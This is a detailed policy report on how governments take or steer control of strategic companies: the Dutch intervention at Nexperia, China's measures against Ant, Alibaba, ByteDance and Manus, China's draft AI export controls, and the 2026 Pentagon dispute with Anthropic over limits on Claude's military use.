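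Wingtech sued Nexperia and other defendants in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for carrying out what it called discriminatory Dutch measures (Zhang Jie, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze covered its holdings in Chinese subsidiaries and did not disrupt daily business. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and its own Chinese unit in the Netherlands, putting its losses at $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

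On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech and its leaders from interfering with Nexperia's business. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan, one of which demanded all of Nexperia's shares for free if the Dutch investigation continued. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

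Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. It accuses the officials of planning expropriation, saying they proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority or divide the company, and argue that Wingtech's own actions have already divided it. They say returning control to Wingtech would expose Nexperia to export controls in several countries.

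By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70 percent of their value since the start of the year (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). The affair began with a Dutch minister's order that lasted seven weeks, but the courts have kept Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, from running the company for more than a year.

### A veto agreed in advance and control taken in an emergency

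Investors can read Rolls-Royce's 15 percent limit before they buy shares, and pay less if it bothers them. Wingtech bought Nexperia with no such condition and lost control of it six years later. The Dutch government was responding to conduct it could not have predicted in 2019, but an owner who loses control this way has a stronger grievance than one who accepted a veto at the start, and its government has a better excuse to retaliate.

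A golden share on the Belgian model might have helped in 2025 by requiring Nexperia to notify the ministry before moving patents, money or production equipment out of the group. After a debate in December 2025, Grinwis and other Dutch legislators argued in *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* (2025) that the country might need more tools than its investment-screening law. But a golden share's duty to notify works only if managers obey it, and the ministry believed that Zhang was acting without his colleagues' knowledge. The share also would not have let the minister suspend him.

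China may have been retaliating against both the Dutch order and the new American rule, published the day before. When Britain ordered Nexperia to sell the Welsh factory in 2022, Beijing protested but did not cut off exports. That order took one plant from Nexperia and left Wingtech in control of the rest. A German case that year was closer to the Dutch one. Germany put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a trustee in April, and about five weeks later Russia imposed sanctions on the subsidiary and stopped supplying it with gas. Germany and the Netherlands each took control of a whole company that depended on its owner's country for something it could not quickly replace.

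No foreign government controlled most of the production at Rolls-Royce or BAE, so Britain's golden shares in those companies are not evidence that a veto agreed in advance would have spared the Dutch an export ban. They do show that such a veto can last for decades with little burden on the state and can keep bidders away without being used.

Frontier AI developers mostly have owners in their home country, so a foreign parent is less likely to be the problem. Location still matters because these companies rent and build data centres in many countries and may keep copies of their model weights there. In Nexperia's case, a Dutch minister and a court together could replace the person in charge at headquarters, but they could not make the managers in Dongguan obey. A government that took emergency control of an AI developer might likewise control its board but not every copy of its models.

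## Ant Group, Alibaba and ByteDance: how China brought its technology companies under control

In the Nexperia case, an independent Dutch court examined the company's conduct for itself. Chinese officials faced no comparable check when they moved against the country's largest private technology companies in late 2020. Without nationalizing any of them, officials used financial supervision, antitrust law and tiny state shareholdings over about three years to change who controlled the companies and what business they could do.

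### The speech and the cancelled share sale

Ant Group grew out of the payment service of Alibaba, the online retailer that Jack Ma founded in 1999. By 2020 more than a billion people used its Alipay app and close to half a billion had borrowed through it, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Kanebridge News. State-owned banks supplied most of the money and carried most of the risk, while Ant earned fees and avoided the capital rules that apply to banks. According to Ant's prospectus, consumer loans on its platform totaled about 1.7 trillion yuan. Ant held only about 2 percent of its lending on its own books.

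On October 24, 2020, Ma addressed a finance conference in Shanghai, with some of the officials he was criticizing in the audience. In the translation by the blog Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to "a seniors club" and said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral. He wanted lenders to judge borrowers by their data instead. He complained that officials were good at stepping in but poor at watching how a business developed. He quoted President Xi Jinping twice to support his argument and mentioned that Ant had priced its shares the night before for the largest listing in history.

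On November 2 the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to what Fortune (2020) called a rare joint meeting. At about the same time, regulators published draft rules for online lenders. According to BOFIT (2020), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, the draft would limit the size of loans and the lenders' own debts, and make platforms fund a much larger share of each loan. The draft set that share at 30 percent. For its consumer loans alone, Ant would have had to provide roughly 500 billion yuan instead of about 35 billion.

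On November 3, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted Ant's share sale. The exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives its reasons in a single paragraph. It cites the regulators' meeting with Ant's leaders and the changed regulatory environment, and concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". The regulators had created both grounds within the previous few days. Ant also dropped the Hong Kong half of the sale and did not go to court. The offering would have raised up to $37 billion and valued the company at more than $300 billion.

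### Turning Ant into a regulated financial group

The four regulators summoned Ant again on December 26. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, accused the company of poor governance, exploiting gaps between regulators, shutting out rivals and harming consumers. He told it to return to its origins in payments and set up a financial holding company with enough capital, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*.

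By April 2021 Ant had a restructuring plan, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated in *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021). The whole group, including its technology business, would apply to become a financial holding company, so that one set of supervisors could see every unit that lent, insured or invested. Ant would separate its two credit products, Huabei and Jiebei, from the payment screen, where shoppers could easily move from paying to borrowing. It would also move its credit-scoring business into a licensed company and shrink Yu'ebao, a money-market fund that was once the largest in the world.

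Ma lost control of Ant in January 2023. Until then he had controlled a majority of its votes through two partnerships. Alibaba (2023) told the Hong Kong exchange that two new entities would run the partnerships, each owned equally by five people, with Ma as one of the ten, and that no shareholder would control Ant. Chen (2023) noted that the change did not affect any owner's economic interest, so Ma kept his shares. It also delayed any new listing, because the exchange Ant had chosen requires two years without a change of controller.

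The state had meanwhile acquired a stake in Ant's consumer-finance unit. On December 30, 2022, regulators approved a plan to raise $1.5 billion for the unit, under which a company owned by the city of Hangzhou became the unit's second-largest shareholder (TechNode, 2023).

On July 7, 2023, the regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) after finding that it had broken rules on corporate governance and consumer protection and had done business reserved for banks and insurers. Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023) reports that they also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which users shared one another's medical costs, and to compensate its users. The next day Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

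### How the regulator set Alibaba's fine

China's antitrust agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, opened its case against Alibaba on December 24, 2020. The company had pressed merchants on Taobao and Tmall not to sell on rival sites, a policy known as "pick one from two". It punished those who refused by keeping them out of promotions or ranking their goods lower in search results.

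Alibaba argued that sales by businesses to consumers were a separate market, but the agency included sales by individuals in the same market. By that definition, Alibaba earned 71 percent of the leading platforms' service revenue in 2019, down from 86 percent in 2015, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*.

Chinese law then allowed a fine of between 1 and 10 percent of the previous year's sales. The agency fined Alibaba 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China of 455.712 billion yuan, which came to 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). The fine could legally have been anywhere from about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. According to the law firm commentary on Mondaq, the agency weighed the nature, extent and duration of the offence. The law gives no formula for converting those factors into a percentage. Later in 2021 the agency fined Meituan, a food-delivery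 company, 3 percent of its sales for similar conduct.

Alibaba received the charges on April 6, 2021, and the decision just four days later because it had waived its rights to respond and to a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The agency also imposed conduct remedies, which consisted of sixteen instructions covering search rankings, fees and the handling of complaints, and a requirement to submit a compliance report every year for three years.

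### A one percent share with a seat on the board

A golden share gives the state a lasting place inside a company, unlike a fine or a restructuring plan. In China, this is usually a stake of about 1 percent in a subsidiary, bought by a state-backed fund. In 2016 the country's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to demand at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald. China included the idea in its rules for online news services in 2017.

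ByteDance is an example of the arrangement. On April 30, 2021, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology acquired 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that this subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The buyer had three state owners: a fund controlled by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China; the national broadcaster; and the investment arm of the Beijing city government. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang.

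The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, when investors valued the ByteDance group at well over $100 billion. The state was paying for influence, and it had the most influence in this subsidiary because Douyin cannot operate without the subsidiary's licences. Documents seen by the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times (2023) carried, described a director with a say over strategy, mergers and senior appointments as well as content. ByteDance did negotiate one limit, which was that the state got a stake only in the Chinese subsidiary and not in the holding company, which also owns TikTok.

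On January 4, 2023, three days before Ma gave up control of Ant, a vehicle of the same regulator's fund also took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over Alibaba's video site Youku and its web browser. The subsidiary's new director, Zhou Mo, shared a name with an official at the regulator. Companies had some room to bargain over which part of the state would invest. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, pushed for an investor from its home city of Shenzhen, and executives at the video site Bilibili wanted one from Shanghai.

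Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the shares in ByteDance and Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, had given the government vetoes over important decisions and a more direct say over content. These shares give the government broader power than the British ones did, because they extend to what a platform publishes every day. The EU's Court of Justice would be unlikely to accept such broad discretion.

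State shareholding did not protect a company from regulators. A fund backed by the internet regulator had held a board seat at Weibo since 2020, yet the regulator fined Weibo 44 times between January and November 2021, according to the Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab*. The fines came to only about $2 million, but Weibo's shares fell almost 10 percent in a day when officials announced another in December.

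### Financial risk, monopoly, data or politics

The financial regulators had the most concrete case. A company that earns fees on loans while banks bear the losses has a reason to lend too freely, and China had recently seen thousands of online lending schemes collapse with their customers' savings. Pekingnology argued in *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* that the complaints were too technical to be persecution, and noted that no technology regulators had attended the December meeting. Concern about risk explains why officials mostly demanded capital, licences and separation between businesses. It explains the timing less well, because regulators had known Ant's business model for years and had approved its listing application within a month.

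The monopoly explanation doesn't account for the timing either, though exclusive dealing by a dominant company would draw scrutiny in the United States or Europe too. Alibaba's exclusive dealing policy went back to 2015, its market share had been shrinking, and China had had an antitrust law since 2008. The change came in December 2020, when the Communist Party's leaders called for stronger action against monopoly and the "disorderly expansion of capital". Pan began his account of the Ant talks with that instruction.

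Ant's restructuring plan required the company to break its "information monopoly" and protect personal and national information. The ride-hailing company Didi offers better evidence of the state's worries about data. Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, which raised the possibility that American authorities would demand sensitive records. Two days later, China's internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review. App stores then had to remove Didi's app, and in July 2022 the regulator fined the company about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

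The evidence for a political motive comes largely from unnamed officials. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2020 that Xi himself decided to stop Ant's listing (summarized in Malay Mail, 2020). The newspaper's later report, in Kanebridge News, drew on more than a dozen officials and government advisers, who described an investigation, begun before Ma's speech, into who would profit from the listing. The investigation found two investors behind several layers of investment companies: Boyu Capital, co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin, and a group led by the son-in-law of another former member of the Party's top committee. Both men belonged to circles that could challenge Xi. Ant replied that it had fully disclosed its shareholders.

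If that account is right, Ma's speech probably hardened a decision that was already forming. Anger at Ma alone cannot explain the campaign, which also hit Tencent, whose founder had made no such speech. The explanations are more compatible than their advocates tend to allow. Financial and antitrust officials had real complaints but lacked the backing to pursue them against such well-connected companies until the change at the top provided it. The golden shares are the exception, because a right to review content does nothing for financial stability or competition. It makes sense mainly as political control over what people read and watch.

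### What the campaign cost

Alibaba, Tencent and other large technology companies lost about $1.1 trillion in Hong Kong market value between the collapse of Ant's listing and July 2023, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. That figure overstates the effect of regulation. The Citizen cited slower economic growth and fear that the United States would expel Chinese companies from its stock exchanges as other causes.

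Event studies separate these causes better. They compare the change in a share's price over a few days with the change that the whole market's movement would predict, and attribute the difference, the "abnormal return", to the news. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, found that Alibaba's abnormal return was between -8 and -18 percent when the agency announced its investigation. When the agency imposed the record fine, the shares rose, by as much as 9 percent in New York. They infer that investors had expected a far worse outcome and were relieved.

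In China, a technology company's shares fall when an investigation opens, because the company is unlikely to win. Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* applied the same method to American platforms and found that their shares barely moved when American or European authorities opened a case and fell only when the outcome came.

Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares fell 17 to 25 percent further than expected. Khoo and his colleagues also estimated how Alibaba would have done without the case, using a weighted mixture of similar companies (a "synthetic Alibaba"), and concluded that the case reduced its gross profit margin by 7 to 9 percent. The fine was only 1.8 percent of the longer-run loss in value. But shares in JD, a rival that was supposed to benefit from the case, lost 17 to 20 percent over the same period, so much of the damage came from fear about the whole sector.

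That fear reached companies that had done nothing wrong. In February 2021 China issued antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, and Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, tested whether start-ups gained from them. They compared 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not, using data from 2020 to 2022. This method, which the Bell studies also used, is called difference-in-differences. After the guidelines, monthly investments fell by 22.66 percent and the number of new companies by 17.37 percent in the 41 industries, relative to the others. Early-stage funding shrank most. Founders who did start companies moved away from business models that resembled the platforms'.

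The estimate is reliable only if nothing else hit those 41 industries harder than others, and something may have. Observers quoted in KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda* saw the split between the United States and China as the main cause of the fall in start-up investment, because Chinese funds used to raise dollars from American universities and pension funds. If that money had favoured internet companies, part of the effect of losing it would be counted as an effect of the guidelines. The researchers found no sign that investors were moving their capital abroad.

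After the Bell break-up, by contrast, inventors outside AT&T produced more inventions. AT&T's rivals knew from the court's decree what AT&T could no longer do to them, while Chinese founders could not tell which successful business would next draw objections from officials.

### The turn back towards private business

The government softened its tone toward the platforms before it changed any law. On the day it fined Ant, the central bank said the platforms had corrected most of their problems and that it would now supervise the industry as a whole. The state planning agency had praised Tencent and Alibaba that week. Fortune (2023) interpreted the fines on Ant and Tencent as the end of the crackdown, and Alibaba's shares rose more than 6 percent. In August 2024 the antitrust agency announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of corrections.

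On February 17, 2025, Xi held a symposium in Beijing for the heads of private companies. Ma sat in the front row. Tencent's founder attended, as did Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose AI model had set off a fall in American technology shares three weeks earlier. Xi told them that the Party's basic policy towards private business would not change and urged them to show what they could do. He had practical reasons to court them, since China's property market had slumped, private investment was weak, and China relied heavily on private companies in its contest with the United States over chips and AI.

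The Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first national law devoted to private business, took effect on May 20, 2025. It promises private companies equal access to any market not on an official list of restricted sectors. It limits officials' power to freeze a company's property or charge it arbitrary fees, and it requires public bodies to pay small suppliers on time. It also affirms the Party's leadership over the private economy. The law may help a good deal when officials in a distant county freeze a factory owner's accounts, but it would have helped Ant little in 2020, because regulators stopped the company's share sale with a meeting, a draft rule and a stock exchange decision.

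The campaign ended, but most of the controls stayed. The law does not cancel golden shares or restore a founder's lost votes. The platform guidelines and the data laws of 2021 remain, and a 2022 amendment to the antitrust law lets the agency multiply a fine by two to five in especially serious cases. Sayari (2026), a company that analyses corporate records, was still using the stakes in Alibaba and ByteDance in April to teach its clients how to recognize a golden share. Chinese company records do not label golden shares, so outsiders have to look for clues, such as a state fund holding about 1 percent or a new director with no previous connection to the business. Nobody outside the government can therefore say with confidence how many there are.

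## China and its AI developers since 2025

The campaign of 2020 to 2023 made China's large internet platforms obey the state. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials have worried more about losing AI companies than about disciplining them. Most of their measures have been meant to keep engineers, companies and technology in the country.

### Permission to travel

DeepSeek's staff were the first known to face travel limits. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Since the start of 2026 the state itself has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

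In September officials began telling some specialists that the travel limits now covered their families. The spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies need Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) adds that the limits also apply to private trips, and that such limits are not new in China.

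Chinese law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if their departure might harm national security. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people need permission to leave or why officials might refuse it. The restrictions fall on employees and formally take nothing from the companies' owners.

### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The officials' fear of losing talent grew after Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports by itself. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. That summer the start-up became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

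Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an inquiry. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, part of the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) describes the sequence. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). But under China's Foreign Investment Law a security-review decision is final, so the companies could not appeal to a Chinese court.

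*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August Manus announced that it was independent again and warned some users that it would delete the data they had created since the purchase. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the founders took back control, but that ownership remained unsettled and Tencent could become the largest shareholder.

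The Dutch authorities could not make Nexperia's managers in Dongguan obey them, but Manus in Singapore and its buyer Meta in California obeyed the Chinese order. Both companies probably had too much to lose in China to refuse, since Manus's founders are Chinese citizens and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers.

Manus was not a frontier AI developer. At its launch it ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the state was not protecting the weights of a leading Chinese model. The order makes more sense as a warning to other companies. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai had criticized companies that develop a product in China, move to Singapore and sell to an American buyer.

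### The draft export controls of October 2026

The commerce ministry had been working on a more general rule since June 2026. It consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and the model developer Zhipu on how to keep technology and promising start-ups from Western buyers, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. People in the industry warned that tight controls would slow innovation and make Chinese companies lose foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

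On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The draft would not affect most of the companies' foreign business. Companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence for those it lists as restricted. They may export any other technology freely once they have registered the contract, according to the commerce ministry's explanation of an earlier revision, reported in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

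The prohibited technologies include AI tools that write and mutate malicious code. The ban also covers the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of agents that serve defence, central government functions or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The restricted list matters more to commercial developers. As 荣 sets out the thresholds, a model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

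- The developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting duty.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The restricted list has separate thresholds for agents. It covers systems that can reliably split a task into 20 or more steps and systems in which 60 or more agents work together at once. It also covers techniques for using AI to find software flaws.

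The rules a company must follow for a restricted model depend on how it takes the model abroad. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the differences in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster, 央视新闻.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
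| Publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs it in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence |

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 names three models above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft would affect ERNIE most because Baidu has not published it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the threshold, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but would qualify by its ranking. The draft hardly affects it, though, because DeepSeek has published the weights.

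The public could comment until November 15, but the announcement by 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day it appeared. The new duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way. Companies must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

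Registration would give officials early notice of another sale like that of Manus, though it is not a licence. Automatic licences for open-source models would also give them early notice of releases. Chinese developers have published their best models without asking the commerce ministry, but under the draft they would have to file first. Officials could later tighten the terms without creating a new system.

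### Registration at home and state money

The state already controls the release of public AI services inside China. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified control of information as a central goal of China's first AI rules. Registration therefore deals mainly with the content a chatbot might produce for the public, and much less with what a model could do in a laboratory.

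State funds have also bought stakes in some developers. In March 2025 investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu, and a state-owned group from Zhuhai added 500 million. These were ordinary equity investments, far larger than the 2 million yuan that bought a board seat at ByteDance's subsidiary. Local governments compete to attract new industries, which explains such investments at least as well as a wish for control. DeepSeek instead grew on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

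### Steering or seizure

China's government could take over an AI developer, and the courts probably wouldn't stop it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in mid-2026, argues that the government has little reason to do so. Officials can already shape a company through licences, data rules, the allocation of computing power, state purchases and partnerships with state-owned firms. American export controls have made chips scarce in China, so a company that needs more computing power has a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever allocates it.

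The article also argues that frontier AI depends on young engineers who want to work on hard problems, publish their results and share in a company's success. If the state took over a laboratory, its best people might leave and its work might slow down, even with privileged access to state computers. The article concludes that the government will build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the industry and leave the companies private.

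Events since then fit the first half of the argument well. The state has not expropriated any leading developer. It consulted the large companies before drafting the export controls, and the controls exempt their main ways of earning money abroad. In August 2026 the internet regulator issued a five-year plan to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete internationally, according to analysts at Trivium China, a research firm.

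The travel limits suggest that officials' main fear is not that pressure will drive researchers away, since even executives' children must ask permission to go on holiday. Officials seem to expect that they can keep people by force when incentives are not enough. This may work for those already on the list, but Bloomberg noted that it could push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before the state takes an interest in them. That damage would show only after some years, as fewer people returned from foreign universities.

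The term "steering" should also be used narrowly, because it could cover almost anything short of expropriation. The state went well beyond guidance when it cancelled a completed sale. By late 2026 it decided who could buy a Chinese-founded AI company and whether the company's leaders could go abroad, which already amounted to a considerable degree of soft nationalization. The companies still decided what to train and, for the most part, what to publish.

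The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which the government might go further:

- A company whose model the state cannot do without resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or social unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
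- An American laboratory reaches a dangerous new level of capability while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Developers escape the state's control of computing power, through foreign data centres or foreign ownership.

The article considers the fourth perhaps the most important. American developers' unreleased models have made it more pressing since then, though Chinese officials cannot know exactly how capable those models are. Manus came close to the fifth, and the state responded by blocking the sale rather than taking the company. The article expects that even in a crisis the state would tighten licensing, require government access and issue direct instructions before any change of ownership. The October draft is a mild form of tighter licensing.

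The forecast's weak point is its assumption that private developers will keep cooperating. No leading Chinese laboratory has publicly refused the armed forces as Anthropic did in the United States, so nobody can yet tell how much defiance the state would tolerate.

### Safety as an official reason

Chinese officials now give safety as a reason for controlling AI. In the interview carried by 央视新闻, the commerce ministry's spokesperson warned that non-state groups might obtain AI that writes malicious code and endanger China and the rest of the world. The spokesperson said the controls should keep AI under human control, and called on countries to work together on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control.

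The state's actions towards its leading developers mostly have grounds other than safety. The travel limits are meant to prevent leaks, and the Manus order rested on national security. Among the export controls, the entries on malicious code and software flaws come closest to being safety measures, since those tools are dangerous whoever holds them, but a company can still develop the same tools at home. The ten-best threshold reflects competitive position, and the ministry plans to drop technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated. Open-source releases get automatic licences, although a developer can never recall published weights. A rule written mainly to prevent catastrophe would probably have treated open release as the riskiest case.

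Some domestic rules are based on safety, in the sense of protecting users. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao), a lawyer's summary of measures from July 2026 on AI ethics, agents and human-like chatbots, traces them to the principle that AI should not harm, deceive or exploit people. Some large platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the new requirements, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April, ten agencies issued rules that make institutions mainly responsible for ethics reviews of their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

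None of these measures limits the training of a model that might escape its developer's control, although the commerce ministry's spokesperson named loss of control as a risk. A comprehensive AI law could limit such training. The national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for both 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

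## The Pentagon and Anthropic: the supply-chain risk designation of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic tested how much defiance the US government would tolerate, which no Chinese laboratory has yet done with its own government. The US government penalized the company within a week. Anthropic sued in two courts, which examined largely the same events and disagreed. The lawsuits made many of the private emails and memos public.

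### What Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The department's counterintelligence agency had cleared the company for top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment in one of the two lawsuits, lists these facts as undisputed.

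Anthropic's contract terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see what the military typed into Claude.

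In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

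Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. His objection to surveillance was partly practical too, because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern. For example, American agencies can buy commercial data on people's movements without a warrant, and an AI system could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone.

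On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts, not only Anthropic's. Amodei made the disagreement public that month in a long essay on the dangers of AI, and again in a newspaper interview in February. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

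Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

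Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and put them first, and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime, and one that breaks another contract in order to comply is legally protected from the other customer. In 2020 President Trump invoked the act to make General Motors prioritize ventilators for Covid patients.

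It is not clear that the Defense Production Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The military already had Claude, and the dispute was over the conditions of sale. Under the rules that implement the act, a supplier may turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms or wants something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons would be a new product. The government could have answered that a priority order would be pointless if the supplier still controlled how the product was used. No court had to decide, because the administration chose the supply-chain risk designation instead. An order under the act would at least have had a statutory basis, which President Truman's seizure of the steel mills lacked.

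Anthropic refused a second time on February 26, in a public statement. Amodei acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department was demanding.

### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

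A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order. It directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to both the Pentagon and Anthropic, to choose between them. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban, but he never withdrew it.

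Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The Treasury and the federal regulator of housing finance ended their use of Claude. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work involving Anthropic's models.

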